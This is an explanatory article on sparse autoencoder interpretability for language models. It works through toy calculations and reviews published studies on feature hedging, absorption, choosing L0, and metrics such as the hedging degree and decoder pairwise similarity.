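where B is the number of bits per strength and n is the width. For an autoencoder on GPT-2 Small with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, and 7 bits per strength, this gives 1,405 bits. Sending the model's 768 activation values directly would take 5,376 bits. An extreme dictionary of the kind Gao and colleagues described, with a separate latent for every possible input, would need 13,993 bits.

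They apply the idea to two features, A and B, each either present or absent. One dictionary has a latent for each feature. The other has latents for A alone, B alone and both together, and always has the lower L0. They compare the dictionaries by adding up the entropy of each latent, which is the average number of bits needed to report whether it is active. The table shows this calculation for two features that are each present on 10% of inputs.

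| Inputs with both features | Correlation | L0, separate | L0, composed | Bits, separate | Bits, composed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 2% | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.938 | 0.946 |
| 3% | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| 8% | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

Separate latents give a shorter description length when the features are independent, while a combination latent gives a lower L0 in every row. But the advantage in description length is small, and it disappears at a correlation of about 0.16. Many related features in real data could be more strongly correlated than that, so minimizing description length would still allow many combinations.

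A description-length criterion may accept composed latents even when the features are independent. With 7 bits per strength, the upper bound is 20 bits for a coloured shape described by two of eight factor latents, and about 11 bits for one described by one of fifteen composed latents. Most of the difference comes from sending one strength instead of two. If the two strengths always match, the second is redundant and the composed description is shorter.

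Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits. They trained BatchTopK autoencoders with different widths and numbers of active latents, and compared those with the same reconstruction error. Wide dictionaries with few active latents learned nearly whole digits, while narrow ones with many active latents learned small fragments. An autoencoder between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its latents resembled pen strokes that several digits share.

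In this form, the method only chooses between trained autoencoders. Researchers have to train a set of them, and each still learns its latents under the usual pressure to use as few as possible. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest adding the entropy to the training loss but leave this to future work.

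## Hedging: one latent for several correlated features

Hedging occurs when a dictionary has too few latents, whereas latents for combinations are most likely when it has more than it needs. For example, an autoencoder that has a latent for "dog" but none for "golden retriever" can lower its reconstruction error by turning the "dog" direction slightly towards the "golden retriever" direction.

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues argue that hedging occurs only when an autoencoder has fewer latents than there are features, and a feature with a latent is correlated with one that has none. They consider both conditions almost certain to hold in autoencoders trained on language models. The first is hard to confirm, but even very wide autoencoders seem to miss some features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also assume a shortage of latents in their synthetic benchmark, where they recommend 4,096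 latents for 16,384 true features.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) lists the hedging paper as a preprint without peer review. Readers can check most of the paper's toy results by hand. Its results on language models warrant more caution because they depend on a new measure.

### Two features, one latent

The simplest experiment uses two perpendicular true features in 50 dimensions, each with strength 1 when present. Feature 1 appears on 25% of inputs. The autoencoder has a single latent, which should point along feature 1 and ignore feature 2. Chanin and colleagues kept this setup and varied how often feature 2 appears with and without feature 1.

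A short calculation predicts the outcome. Suppose the latent has activation 1 whenever feature 1 is present and 0 otherwise. When it is off, the reconstruction is just the decoder's constant offset c. The offset's best component along feature 2 is therefore that feature's average strength on those inputs, which equals P(2 | not 1), the probability of feature 2 when feature 1 is absent. When the latent is on, the best total along feature 2 is P(2 | 1), and the decoder direction has to supply the difference:

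component of feature 2 in the latent = P(2 | 1) − P(2 | not 1)

| Relation | Feature 2 when 1 is present | Feature 2 when 1 is absent | Predicted component | Effect of a stronger L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | 0 | no mixing to remove |
| Hierarchical | 20% | 0% | +0.2 | none |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | +0.1 | can remove the mixing |
| Anti-correlated | 10% | 20% | −0.1 | none |

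The trained autoencoders mixed in feature 2 with the predicted sign in every case. In the hierarchical case, the feature 2 component was about a quarter the size of the feature 1 component in both the encoder and the decoder. This is more than 0.2 because the encoder also changes, giving a higher activation when both features are present.

With independent features, the latent was correct, but the offset wrongly included feature 2 at strength 0.2, exactly the feature's frequency. This adds a small error on the 80% of inputs without feature 2 and removes part of a large error on the other 20%, so the average squared error along feature 2 falls from 0.20 to 0.16. The offset works like a latent that is always active, and it includes part of every feature that has no latent of its own.

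### When the L1 penalty helps

A stronger L1 penalty helped only when the features were positively correlated without forming a hierarchy. In that case, feature 2 appears alone on 7.5% of inputs, and the latent can fire on those inputs if its encoder responds to feature 2. The penalty increases the loss when this happens. Chanin and colleagues found that the latent mixed the features with an L1 coefficient of 0.001 but not with 0.1.

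The sparsity penalty does not discourage hedging when features are hierarchical or anti-correlated. In a hierarchy, the child never appears without its parent, so adding the child to the encoder does not make the latent fire more often. With anti-correlated features, the encoder's component of feature 2 is negative and can only reduce firing.

This argument explains the encoder better than the decoder. Even a latent that fires only with feature 1 would reconstruct the positively correlated data slightly better if its decoder direction included 0.1 of feature 2, and an L1 penalty would not change that. The clean result at an L1 coefficient of 0.1 may therefore depend partly on how training proceeds. By the earlier formula, that coefficient also shrinks an isolated activation by 0.05.

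With a second latent and the low penalty, the autoencoder stopped mixing the features and recovered both exactly, whether they were positively or negatively correlated. So in this model, correlation doesn't distort the learned features if each feature can have its own latent. Hierarchical features are the exception, because adding a second latent replaces hedging with absorption.

### The best direction for a parent and a child

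For a hierarchy, it is possible to work out exactly how much of the child the best latent contains. Chanin and colleagues use a tied autoencoder, in which the latent's encoder row and decoder direction are the same vector d, here of length 1 and with no offsets. The latent's activation on an input x is x·d, and the reconstruction is (x·d)d. By Pythagoras, the squared error is

‖x‖² − (x·d)²

The first term does not depend on d, so the best direction maximizes the average of (x·d)². This average equals dᵀMd, where the matrix M holds the average product of each pair of feature strengths.

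Suppose the parent appears alone with probability 0.3 and together with the child with probability 0.1. The parent is then present on 0.4 of inputs, the child on 0.1, and both on 0.1, so

M = rows (0.4, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1)

The unit vector that maximizes dᵀMd is the eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue (an eigenvector is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning). The eigenvalues are 0.430 and 0.070. The eigenvector for the larger one is (0.957, 0.290), in which the child's component is 0.30 times the parent's. The average squared length of the inputs is 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5, so a latent along this direction leaves an error of 0.5 − 0.430 = 0.070. A latent along the parent leaves an error of 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.100.

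Swapping the two probabilities gives a matrix with rows (0.4, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.3). The ratio of child to parent rises to 0.85, so the latent is close to an even mixture of the two features.

| Parent alone / with child | Latent | Child relative to parent | Error, parent alone | Error, both | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 / 0.1 | pure parent | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
| 0.3 / 0.1 | best | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.070 |
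| 0.1 / 0.3 | pure parent | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.300 |
| 0.1 / 0.3 | best | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.046 |

The pure latent reconstructs the parent perfectly when the parent appears alone but misses the child completely when both appear. Squared error penalizes large errors disproportionately, so the best latent spreads the error over both kinds of input.

If the parent appears alone with probability p and with the child with probability q, the ratio is

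r = (√(p² + 4q²) − p) / 2q

The value of r is zero only if q is zero, so any child that ever appears gets mixed in. For a child that seldom accompanies its parent, r is close to q/p. The formula also fits the trained autoencoder in the hierarchical experiment, where p was 0.20 and q was 0.05. These values give an r of 0.24, close to the quarter that Chanin and colleagues found.

None of these calculations includes a sparsity term, so reconstruction error alone is enough to cause hedging. Adding an L1 penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 increases the mixing only very slightly. The ratio goes from 0.303 to 0.306 in the first case and from 0.847 to 0.851 in the second. The loss curves that Chanin and colleagues plotted also show no visible shift in the minimum.

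A latent like the first one would still look like a "dog" latent to a researcher reading its top examples, but its activation would be 30% higher on golden retrievers than on other dogs. Adding its direction to a model's activations, a common way to steer behaviour, would push the model towards golden retrievers as well as dogs.

### Many missing features

An earlier LessWrong post by Chanin and colleagues reported most of these toy results and also covered a larger model with 20 true features and five latents. Five of the features were uncorrelated with one another and appeared on about 25% of inputs. The other 15 had random correlations and appeared on about 10%. The five latents mainly learned the five common features, but every latent also contained components of the other 15. These components became much larger when the researchers raised the frequency of the correlated features to 15%.

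Small components from many children can add up to a large distortion. Another of their toy models has one parent and 14 children. Each child is present on 2% of inputs, and the parent is present whenever at least one child is, which is 24.6% of the time. For a latent that fires exactly when the parent is present, each child's component is about 0.08 by the rule for two features. No single child would stand out in the latent, but because the children are perpendicular, their combined length is 0.30 times the parent's, the same distortion as from the single child above.

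Real hierarchies may often look like this. Every noun in a text is some specific noun, so a "noun" feature might never appear without one of its children. This may weaken the post's suggestion that the mixing from each child would be small because a parent such as "noun" would usually appear without any given child.

### Replacing the squared error

If squaring the error causes the mixing, a loss based on the error's unsquared length should cause less. In the parent-and-child model, the average error length is q for a pure parent latent and p/√2 for a latent halfway between parent and child. Every direction between these two gives a larger average error than the better of them. The pure parent latent therefore has the lowest loss when the parent appears alone more than about 1.4 times as often as it appears with the child. The post demonstrates this with p = 0.35 and q = 0.2, which give an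 average error length of 0.20 for the pure latent and 0.25 for the halfway latent.

But the other end point is often a local minimum, where training can get stuck. Chanin and colleagues proposed "snap loss", which trains on squared error until the latents are near the true features and then switches to error length. It removed the hedging in the hierarchical, correlated and anti-correlated one-latent models and brought the offset back to zero. In the 20-feature model, it worked well when the correlated features appeared on 10% of inputs but failed at 15%. It also failed in the 14-child model, where a pure parent latent never reconstructs any input exactly.

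On language models, snap loss made no clear difference. BatchTopK autoencoders with 8,192 latents reconstructed activations equally well at each L0 with either loss, and wider ones scored no better on benchmarks with snap loss. Chanin and colleagues infer that hedging in language models is either very large or too small to notice. Because those possibilities are so different, the result is weak evidence about the amount of hedging. Both toy failures also suggest that snap loss would work poorly on realistic data even if squared error causes hedging.

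### The hedging degree

Chanin and colleagues look for hedging in language models by adding latents. If an old latent contains part of a missing feature and a new latent takes over that feature, the old latent's decoder direction should lose that part, so it should shift along the new latent's direction.

The first test used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and an L1 autoencoder that began with 64 latents and gained 64 at a time until it had 512. Between 40% and 50% of the change in the old decoder directions lay in the space spanned by the newest 64 latents, compared with about 2% for 64 random directions. The share fell as the autoencoder grew.

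*Feature Hedging* turns this test into a score called the hedging degree. The researchers train an autoencoder, make a copy with N extra latents, and continue training both on the same tokens. For each old latent i, δᵢ is the difference between its decoder direction in the extended autoencoder and in the other one, with all directions scaled to length 1. The score is

h = average over old latents of (‖δᵢ along the new latents‖ − ‖δᵢ along N random directions‖)

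where "along" means the part of δᵢ that a weighted sum of those directions can reproduce. Continuing to train the original removes changes that would have happened anyway, and the second term removes the overlap expected from random movement.

In the parent-and-child example, if a second latent represented the child exactly, the old direction could move from (0.957, 0.290) to (1, 0). The component of this change along the child is 0.29, which would be the latent's contribution to h before subtracting the random term.

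Chanin and colleagues measure the decoder because absorption mainly affects the encoder. Absorption gives the parent latent's encoder a negative component of the child feature, but it can leave the parent's decoder direction free of the child. They conclude that any change in the old decoder directions must come from hedging.

### Results in language models

They measured h with 64 new latents on Gemma 2 2B, and on Llama 3.2 1B as a check. Each autoencoder trained on 250 million tokens before the extension and 250 million after it. The widths ranged from 128 to 65,536.

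Hedging was much worse in narrow autoencoders, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell sharply as width increased but never reached zero. Layer made little difference. Very low L0 increased the hedging degree in BatchTopK autoencoders, though far less than low width did. The LessWrong post *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* treats having too few active latents as another form of the shortage of latents in a narrow autoencoder.

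BatchTopK autoencoders had a higher hedging degree than L1 ones. Chanin and colleagues suggest that the L1 penalty may remove some of the mixing between positively correlated features, as it did in the one-latent model. BatchTopK, which prevents shrinkage, would then lack this partial protection against hedging. But the BatchTopK autoencoders also usually had 25 active latents, while the L1 ones had about 50, and their learning rate was more than four times as high, which could make the old directions move further after the extension.

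In one case study, Chanin and colleagues trained an L1 autoencoder with 8,192 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, added one more latent, and continued training. The new latent learned to fire on links to CSS stylesheets, which control how web pages look. The old latent that had lost the most along the new latent's direction was latent 3094, which fires on "rel", an HTML attribute that states how a linked file relates to the page.

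This fits the parent-and-child model well. Pages use "rel" mainly to link stylesheets, but also to link other files such as icons and manifests. If "rel" appears with a stylesheet more often than without, the formula predicts a latent with a large stylesheet component, as in the case where the ratio was 0.85. The researchers chose this latent because it had changed most, so it is not typical. They also did not test whether the changed latent detected "rel" more accurately than before.

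### What the hedging degree can miss

The hedging degree h can be positive even without hedging, because random directions are a weak baseline. Language model activations vary much more in some directions than in others. New latents tend to point where the activations vary most, and the old decoder directions tend to move there too, so the two can overlap more than random directions would predict. Comparing the movement with 64 trained latents from a different autoencoder would be a stricter test. Without that test, the finding that h never reached zero is weaker evidence of hedging than the difference between narrow and wide autoencoders.

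That difference is harder to interpret because h is an average over all the old latents. Adding 64 latents to a dictionary of 128 enlarges it by half, while adding them to one of 65,536 enlarges it by a tenth of a percent. If each new latent removed a component from ten old ones, 13 new latents would be enough to affect the whole small dictionary, but all 64 would affect less than 1% of the large one. h would then be lower for the large dictionary even if its affected latents were just as badly mixed. The toy models support the claim that narrowness causes hedging, but the measured curve probably exaggerates how fast hedging declines as dictionaries get wider.

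The score also depends on N. In an autoencoder with 8,192 latents, h rose until there were about 250 new latents. Adding 64 latents can only remove components of the features those latents take over, so most of the mixing could remain. So h is useful for comparing autoencoders but not for estimating how much of a latent is wrong.

The decoders of some mixed latents would not change at all when new latents are added. Suppose the dictionary has a latent for golden retrievers and none for dogs. By the rule for two features, the retriever latent should contain nearly the whole "dog" direction if other dogs are rare. If a new latent then learns "dog", the retriever latent can keep the "dog" direction through absorption. Its decoder stays the same, so h does not detect the mixing, which was present before and after the new latent was added.

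Absorption can also change the score when the old latent is the parent. If the new child latent's decoder points halfway between parent and child, the movement that scored 0.29 in the toy example scores 0.17. The length of a projection has no sign, so h does not show whether a latent lost or gained a component. The claim that decoder changes must come from hedging is therefore too strong, though absorption alone would not explain why old parent directions move.

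A measure that works on a finished autoencoder would take less compute, since h requires more training every time. Chanin and colleagues considered the length of the decoder offset, which collects missing features in the toy models and should shrink as the dictionary grows. In Gemma 2 2B it shrank at first but began to grow again between 2,000 and 4,000 latents. The offset was generally shorter in wider autoencoders among those Google had released for the same layer, which have 16,000 to a million latents, and it was also shorter at low L0. The researchers have only a tentative explanation for the first pattern and none for the link with L0.

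Comparing encoder rows with decoder directions does not detect hedging either. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe hedging as a mismatch between the two, and rule it out as an explanation for their results on Pythia-160m because the latents they examined had a median encoder-decoder cosine similarity of 0.94. But in the toy models, hedging changes the encoder and decoder in about the same way, so a badly hedged latent would also have a high similarity.

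The largest language model in these tests had about 2 billion parameters, and the widest autoencoder had 65,536 latents. Autoencoders with millions of latents may hedge much less, or they may hedge mainly with rarer features that 64 new latents would seldom pick up. Chanin and colleagues suspect that hedging helps explain why sparse autoencoders do worse than simple supervised classifiers at detecting concepts. The mechanism makes this plausible, but *Feature Hedging* does not measure how much of that gap would close without hedging.

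## Setting the number of active latents too low

A dictionary with a latent for every feature can still hedge if too few latents are allowed to fire on each input. When a feature is present but its latent has to stay off, the latents that do fire can lower the error by representing part of that feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso study this form of hedging in *Sparse but Wrong*, first released in August 2025.

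### Five features and a budget of 1.8

Their smallest model has five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each is present on 40% of inputs, so an input contains two on average. They call this average the true L0. Feature 0 has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK autoencoder with five latents and an L0 of 2 learned all five features exactly.

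They then set L0 to 1.8. BatchTopK allows a fractional L0 because its limit applies to a whole batch. Training started from the correct dictionary, so a bad starting point could not explain any errors, but the autoencoder still moved away from it. The latents for features 1 to 4 each picked up a positive component of feature 0, but no component of one another's features. When the correlation was −0.4, the component of feature 0 was negative.

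Even a small shortage can cause mixing, since an L0 of 1.8 leaves out only one active feature in ten. The mixing grew with the strength of the correlation and the size of the shortage, and there was none at zero correlation. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents bore almost no resemblance to the features. When the features overlapped slightly, even 1.8 distorted the latents too much to show a clear pattern, so the researchers used 1.9.

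The negative components could affect many latents. A "French poetry" latent might contain small negative amounts of "Harry Potter" and thousands of other topics that rarely appear with French poetry. Adding the latent's direction to a model's activations would then push the model away from all of those topics, and the reverse of a feature direction may not represent anything in the model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this helps explain why steering with sparse autoencoders often disappoints, but they did not test it.

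### Why training leaves the correct dictionary

Two theorems in the paper's appendix explain the drift. The first concerns two perpendicular features and two latents, of which only one may fire on each input. The encoder and decoder share their weights, and there are no offsets. Suppose both features have strength 1, feature 1 appears alone with probability P₁, and the two appear together with probability P₁₂. Leave latent 2 on feature 2, and turn latent 1 by an angle θ from feature 1 towards feature 2. The average squared error is

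error = P₁ sin²θ + P₁₂(1 − sin 2θ)

The first term is the error on inputs that contain only feature 1, and the second is the error that remains when both features are present. For a small angle, the first term grows with θ², while the second falls by about 2P₁₂θ. If the features ever appear together, a small enough rotation therefore lowers the total error, so the correct dictionary cannot minimize it.

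In the paper's example, P₁ and P₁₂ are both 0.4. The correct latent has an error of 0.40, while a latent that mixes feature 1 and feature 2 in the ratio 0.6 to 0.4 has an error of 0.154. Because feature 2 never appears alone in this example, the best dictionary has an error of zero. It keeps latent 1 on feature 1 and points latent 2 halfway between the features, which makes latent 2 a composed latent like "red triangle".

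The second theorem covers any number of perpendicular features and a TopK autoencoder with one latent for each. Suppose that on some inputs latent i fires and feature j is present, but latent j is not among the k largest. Call these inputs A. The proof tilts latent i towards feature j by a small amount ε. On the inputs in A, the tilt supplies some of the missing feature, and the error falls in proportion to ε. On the other inputs where latent i fires, the tilt does harm, but only in proportion to ε². The slope of the error at the correct dictionary is

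slope = −2 · P(A) · (average of mᵢmⱼ on A)

where mᵢ and mⱼ are the strengths of the two features. Strengths are positive, so the slope is negative, and the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum. Gradient descent that starts there will leave. The argument applies to nearly every pair of latents at once.

The theorem's condition holds if any input contains more than k features, which can happen even when k equals the average number of features per input. In the five-feature model, about a third of inputs would contain three or more features if the features were independent. Training could therefore push an ordinary TopK autoencoder with k = 2 to mix features. BatchTopK can avoid this by allowing more active latents on inputs with more features and fewer on the others.

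The theorem doesn't fully match the experiments. It always predicts positive mixing, even for independent features, but the trained autoencoders showed no mixing at zero correlation and negative mixing for anti-correlated features. According to a remark in the paper, anti-correlation reverses the slope, but this cannot follow from the formula, because mᵢmⱼ is positive whatever the correlation.

The decoder offset probably accounts for the difference, since the trained autoencoders have one and the theorem leaves it out. The offset can supply the average strength of feature j on inputs where latent j is off. Tilting latent i then helps only if feature j is more common than average when latent i fires. Repeating the calculation for a BatchTopK autoencoder with the best offset gives

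slope = −2 · (covariance of latent i's activation with the unexplained part of feature j)

This is zero for independent features. It favours a positive component for positively correlated features and a negative one for anti-correlated features, as in the experiments. The rule for a dictionary with too few latents gives the same signs.

### Sparsity against reconstruction

Papers that introduce a new autoencoder design usually plot reconstruction quality against L0, and count a design as better if it reconstructs more accurately at the same L0. *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, a companion post to the paper, identifies two assumptions behind these plots: that better reconstruction at a given L0 means a better autoencoder, and that any reasonably low L0 is as valid as any other.

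Results from the model with 50 features and a true L0 of 11 contradict both. At an L0 of 5, the trained dictionary had a lower squared error than the hand-built correct one (2.73 against 4.88). At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained autoencoder explained more than twice as much variance as the correct one, although its latents hardly resembled the true features. At an L0 of 11, training recovered every feature. A method that always found the correct dictionary would therefore look worse than other methods at low L0, and researchers who relied on the plot would reject it.

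The comparison slightly favours the trained autoencoder because it has an offset and the hand-built one doesn't. A rough calculation suggests that adding the best offset to the hand-built one would lower its 4.88 to about 4, so most of the gap would remain.

This weakens some of the evidence for the newer designs. BatchTopK preserved the predictions of Gemma 2 2B better than JumpReLU only when 16 latents were active. If the right L0 for that model is much higher, BatchTopK may have done so by mixing features more effectively. Gated autoencoders also did better than L1 ones on loss recovered. Both comparisons measure how well a reconstruction can replace the original activations, but they don't establish which design has latents closer to the model's features.

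### Too low and too high

In the 50-feature model, an L0 of 5 damaged every latent, with the worst damage to those for frequent features. An L0 of 18 also produced some wrong latents but left many correct. The researchers conclude that setting L0 too low is perhaps even worse than setting it too high.

The post *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* describes a model with 20 features and a true L0 of about 5, in which features 1 to 19 are twice as likely to appear when feature 0 is present. At an L0 of 4, the autoencoder mixed feature 0 into all the other latents. At 3, the mixing was stronger, and the latents for roughly the ten most frequent other features were completely wrong. At 6, some latents were slightly wrong, and at 8, most were completely wrong, but feature 0 was not systematically mixed into them.

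The errors look different because too small a budget lets training reduce the loss by moving away from the correct dictionary, while under too large a budget many dictionaries reconstruct the data perfectly and the loss doesn't favor the correct one. Too large a budget is not always the milder problem. In one model, many correct latents survived an L0 of 18, which is 64% above the true value, but in the other, an L0 of 8, 60% above the true value, did not preserve many. In Bal's toy network, too high a k also ruined most of the dictionary.

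*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), an independent study, also found that few features were recovered when too many latents were active. It covered 200 training runs on data with 256 true features, with the criteria for success fixed in advance. Reconstruction was nearly as good as possible, with about ten times as many latents active as features present. No run recovered all the features, and the average share recovered was below 4% in every condition. No latent met the study's criterion for merging a pair of features, even when every feature belonged to a nested pair, so these failures don't look like hedging.

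An autoencoder can recover from a high L0 if training lowers it gradually. When Chanin and his co-workers reduced k from 10 to 2 during a single run of the 20-feature model, the latents for rare features were the worst at first. At k = 5 all 20 latents were correct, and below that the latents for frequent features began to go wrong. Starting too low is riskier because, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found, the autoencoder can settle permanently in a poor local minimum. They advise starting high and never going below the right value.

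The post also reports training with two budgets at once in the 20-feature model, by adding the reconstruction losses at k = 4 and k = 8. With equal weights the autoencoder still hedged, but with 20 times as much weight on the larger budget it recovered every feature. The larger budget removes the incentive to hedge, and the smaller one rules out many of the arbitrary solutions. Gao and colleagues also trained with a second, larger budget, but gave it only an eighth of the smaller budget's weight, so their version may not have the same effect. The right weight was easy to find in the toy model because its true features were known.

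### Measuring the overlap between latents

In a language model, researchers need a sign of mixing that does not depend on knowing the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose decoder pairwise similarity:

c_dec = average of |cosine similarity of dᵢ and dⱼ| over all pairs of latents

If two latents represent perpendicular features, their similarity is zero. If each also contains some of a third feature, with cosines γᵢ and γⱼ to that feature, their similarity becomes γᵢγⱼ. Mixing a common feature into many latents therefore raises their average similarity, c_dec. The researchers train autoencoders of the same width at many values of L0 and look for the one with the lowest c_dec.

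In the 50-feature model, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still roughly lowest there when the features had to fit into 40 dimensions, which forced them to overlap. The first version of the paper used a different measure, based on how strongly typical inputs project onto latents that should be inactive, which was also lowest at 11.

The measure can miss small amounts of mixing. If two latents each have a cosine of 0.1 with the same unwanted feature, their similarity rises by only 0.01, which is less than the average absolute similarity of 0.017 between two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional activations of Gemma 2 2B. Cosines of 0.3 add 0.09, which is well above that average. A low c_dec is therefore better evidence against heavy mixing than against light mixing spread over many features.

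### Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B

The language model tests used BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents, each trained on 500 million tokens. For Llama 3.2 1B, c_dec had a clear minimum, as in the toy models. For layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, c_dec rose sharply at low L0 but was almost flat over a long range above that. Both curves had an elbow at an L0 of about 200, below which c_dec climbed.

The researchers also measured sparse probing performance on more than 100 classification tasks, and it peaked near the elbow in both models. In a separate test on layer 12 of Gemma, they estimated the right L0 at 200 to 250. They also checked published autoencoders with a known L0 on the website Neuronpedia, and most had an L0 below 100.

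If these estimates are right, low L0 may also have affected the tests of hedging in narrow dictionaries, which usually used far fewer active latents than estimated for the same language model. Some of the mixing attributed to width could have come from low L0, although a narrow dictionary also needs fewer active latents.

The agreement between c_dec and probing is weaker evidence than it appears. A low L0 would hurt probing even if every decoder direction were correct, because a probe can't use a latent to detect a concept when the latent doesn't fire. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic benchmark, raising L0 made latents detect more of the inputs containing their feature, but also fire more often when it was absent. Probing performance could therefore peak at an intermediate L0 even if mixing didn't change.

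Probing also failed to distinguish trained from random directions near the supposed optimum. At an L0 of 225 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Korznikov and colleagues got the same probing score, 0.70, from a fully trained BatchTopK autoencoder and from one with a frozen random decoder. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, a widely used set of tests, and advised against using two of its metrics. The others varied more between repeated runs than researchers had assumed. *Sparse but Wrong* used different probing tasks, but small differences between its scores at neighbouring L0 values deserve similar caution.

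### JumpReLU and BatchTopK at high L0

When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained JumpReLU autoencoders on the 50-feature model, a wide range of penalty coefficients λ led to an L0 close to 11. They credit this to Anthropic's training method.

The toy data probably helped, because it has a wide gap between active features, whose strengths are about 1 with a standard deviation of 0.15, and absent ones, whose strength is 0. With a pure L0 penalty, any λ from 0.04 to 0.25 would put the best threshold between 0.2 and 0.5, inside that gap, so the number of active latents would hardly change. Anthropic's penalty behaves similarly for activations near 1. If a language model has many weak features, there may be no such gap.

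JumpReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders also differed on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, where each was trained on a billion tokens. At low L0, both had high c_dec and poor probing results. At high L0, JumpReLU's c_dec rose much less than BatchTopK's, and its probing results were much better. JumpReLU's c_dec was lowest at an L0 of about 250 to 300, compared with about 200 for BatchTopK.

The researchers suspect that having a separate threshold for each latent explains the difference. Suppose one latent has correct activations above 2 and false ones up to 1, while another has correct activations around 0.6 and false ones up to 0.2. Thresholds of 1.5 for the first and 0.4 for the second separate correct from false activations. A single threshold, which BatchTopK uses after training, either keeps some false activations of the first latent or removes the correct activations of the second.

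A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 750 showed possible signs of this problem. Most inputs projected onto most latents even more weakly than at an L0 of 200, which suggests less mixing. But a separate group of projections was very strong. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think the L0 was too high for some latents and too low for others.

The thresholds fit this explanation only partly. In the JumpReLU autoencoders, they varied more between latents as L0 increased, as expected if each latent finds its own cutoff. But the average threshold also rose, even though a higher threshold should make latents fire less. The researchers suggest that the higher thresholds compensate for a rise in the encoder's biases. Anthropic's method also differs from BatchTopK in letting gradients pass through the threshold to the other weights. The experiment didn't separate the effect of this difference from that of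 having a threshold for each latent.

On *SynthSAEBench*, the two designs had nearly identical probing scores at L0 values of 20 and 25. The true L0 was 34 and the tests covered only values from 15 to 45, so they do not show what happens far above the true L0.

### Whether there is one right L0

Even in synthetic data, the best L0 depends on the width of the dictionary. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an autoencoder only 25 latents for the 50 features, its latents were cleanest near an L0 of 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most frequent features are active on average. Some hedging remained at that L0 because the dictionary was too narrow. In *SynthSAEBench*, they used an L0 of 25 as a good setting for most autoencoders with 4,096 latents, although the true L0 across all 16,384 features is 34. The figure of about 200 for Gemma and Llama may therefore apply only to dictionaries about as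 wide as those they tested.

Setting L0 correctly does not guarantee the right features either. In the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, BatchTopK recovered almost none of the 3,200 features, although its width and L0 matched the data. The successful test in *Sparse but Wrong* used the same number of dimensions but only 50 features, all perpendicular, which is a much easier problem. TopK did recover the features in the harder test when all were equally frequent. This casts doubt on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's expectation that their BatchTopK results will carry over to TopK. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's stricter limit leaves less room for alternative solutions.

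Theoretical results point to the same difficulty. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* concludes that sparse autoencoders generally cannot recover all the true features unless those features are extremely sparse. An older theorem by Donoho and Elad guarantees that a sparse description is unique if it uses few enough directions, and the limit falls as the directions overlap more. If the largest overlap is 0.15, the guarantee covers at most three active features. Because the theorem covers the worst case, recovery can still succeed above that limit, but an L0 of 200 is far above it.

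Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say c_dec is more reliable for ruling out a bad L0, especially one that is too low, than for finding the exact best value. They recommend using it with probing, or alone where no labelled tasks exist, as with models of biological or chemical data. Using c_dec requires training a series of autoencoders. They also tried adjusting L0 automatically during a single run, which worked very well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

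A commenter on *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* asked what the goal should be if a model has almost infinitely many features of decreasing importance. The reply was that, hopefully, only a small or finite number would be active on any one input. That number could still be ambiguous if many features are present very weakly, because it would depend on the threshold for counting a feature as active.

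## Matryoshka autoencoders: less absorption, more hedging

Absorption combines a general feature with a specific one, which can stop a "dog" latent from firing on golden retrievers. Unlike a latent for "red triangle", it needs no extra latent in the dictionary. The standard example comes from *A is for Absorption*, a 2024 paper by David Chanin, James Wilken-Smith and co-workers, published at NeurIPS 2025. The word "short" always starts with S, so an autoencoder can use one latent for all other S-words and another that represents both "short" and "starts with S".

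A researcher who looks at the first latent's top examples will label it "starts with S". The label is right for most words, and the examples don't show the exception. Matryoshka autoencoders make such exceptions much rarer by training small dictionaries inside a large one, but hedging is worst in small dictionaries.

### What absorption saves

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and co-workers prove that absorption lowers the L1 loss. Let f₁ be the general feature and f₂ the specific one, perpendicular and each of strength 1. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

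encoder row 1 = f₁ − δf₂, decoder direction 1 = f₁

encoder row 2 = f₂, decoder direction 2 = f₂ + δf₁

If only the general feature is present, latent 1 fires at 1 and latent 2 stays off. If both are present, latent 1 fires at 1 − δ and latent 2 at 1, and their contributions add up to f₁ + f₂ for every δ. The reconstruction is always perfect, so only the penalty depends on δ. If the general feature appears alone on a fraction p of inputs and with the specific one on a fraction q, the average L1 penalty (before multiplying by λ) is

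p + q(2 − δ)

This is lowest at δ = 1, which is full absorption.

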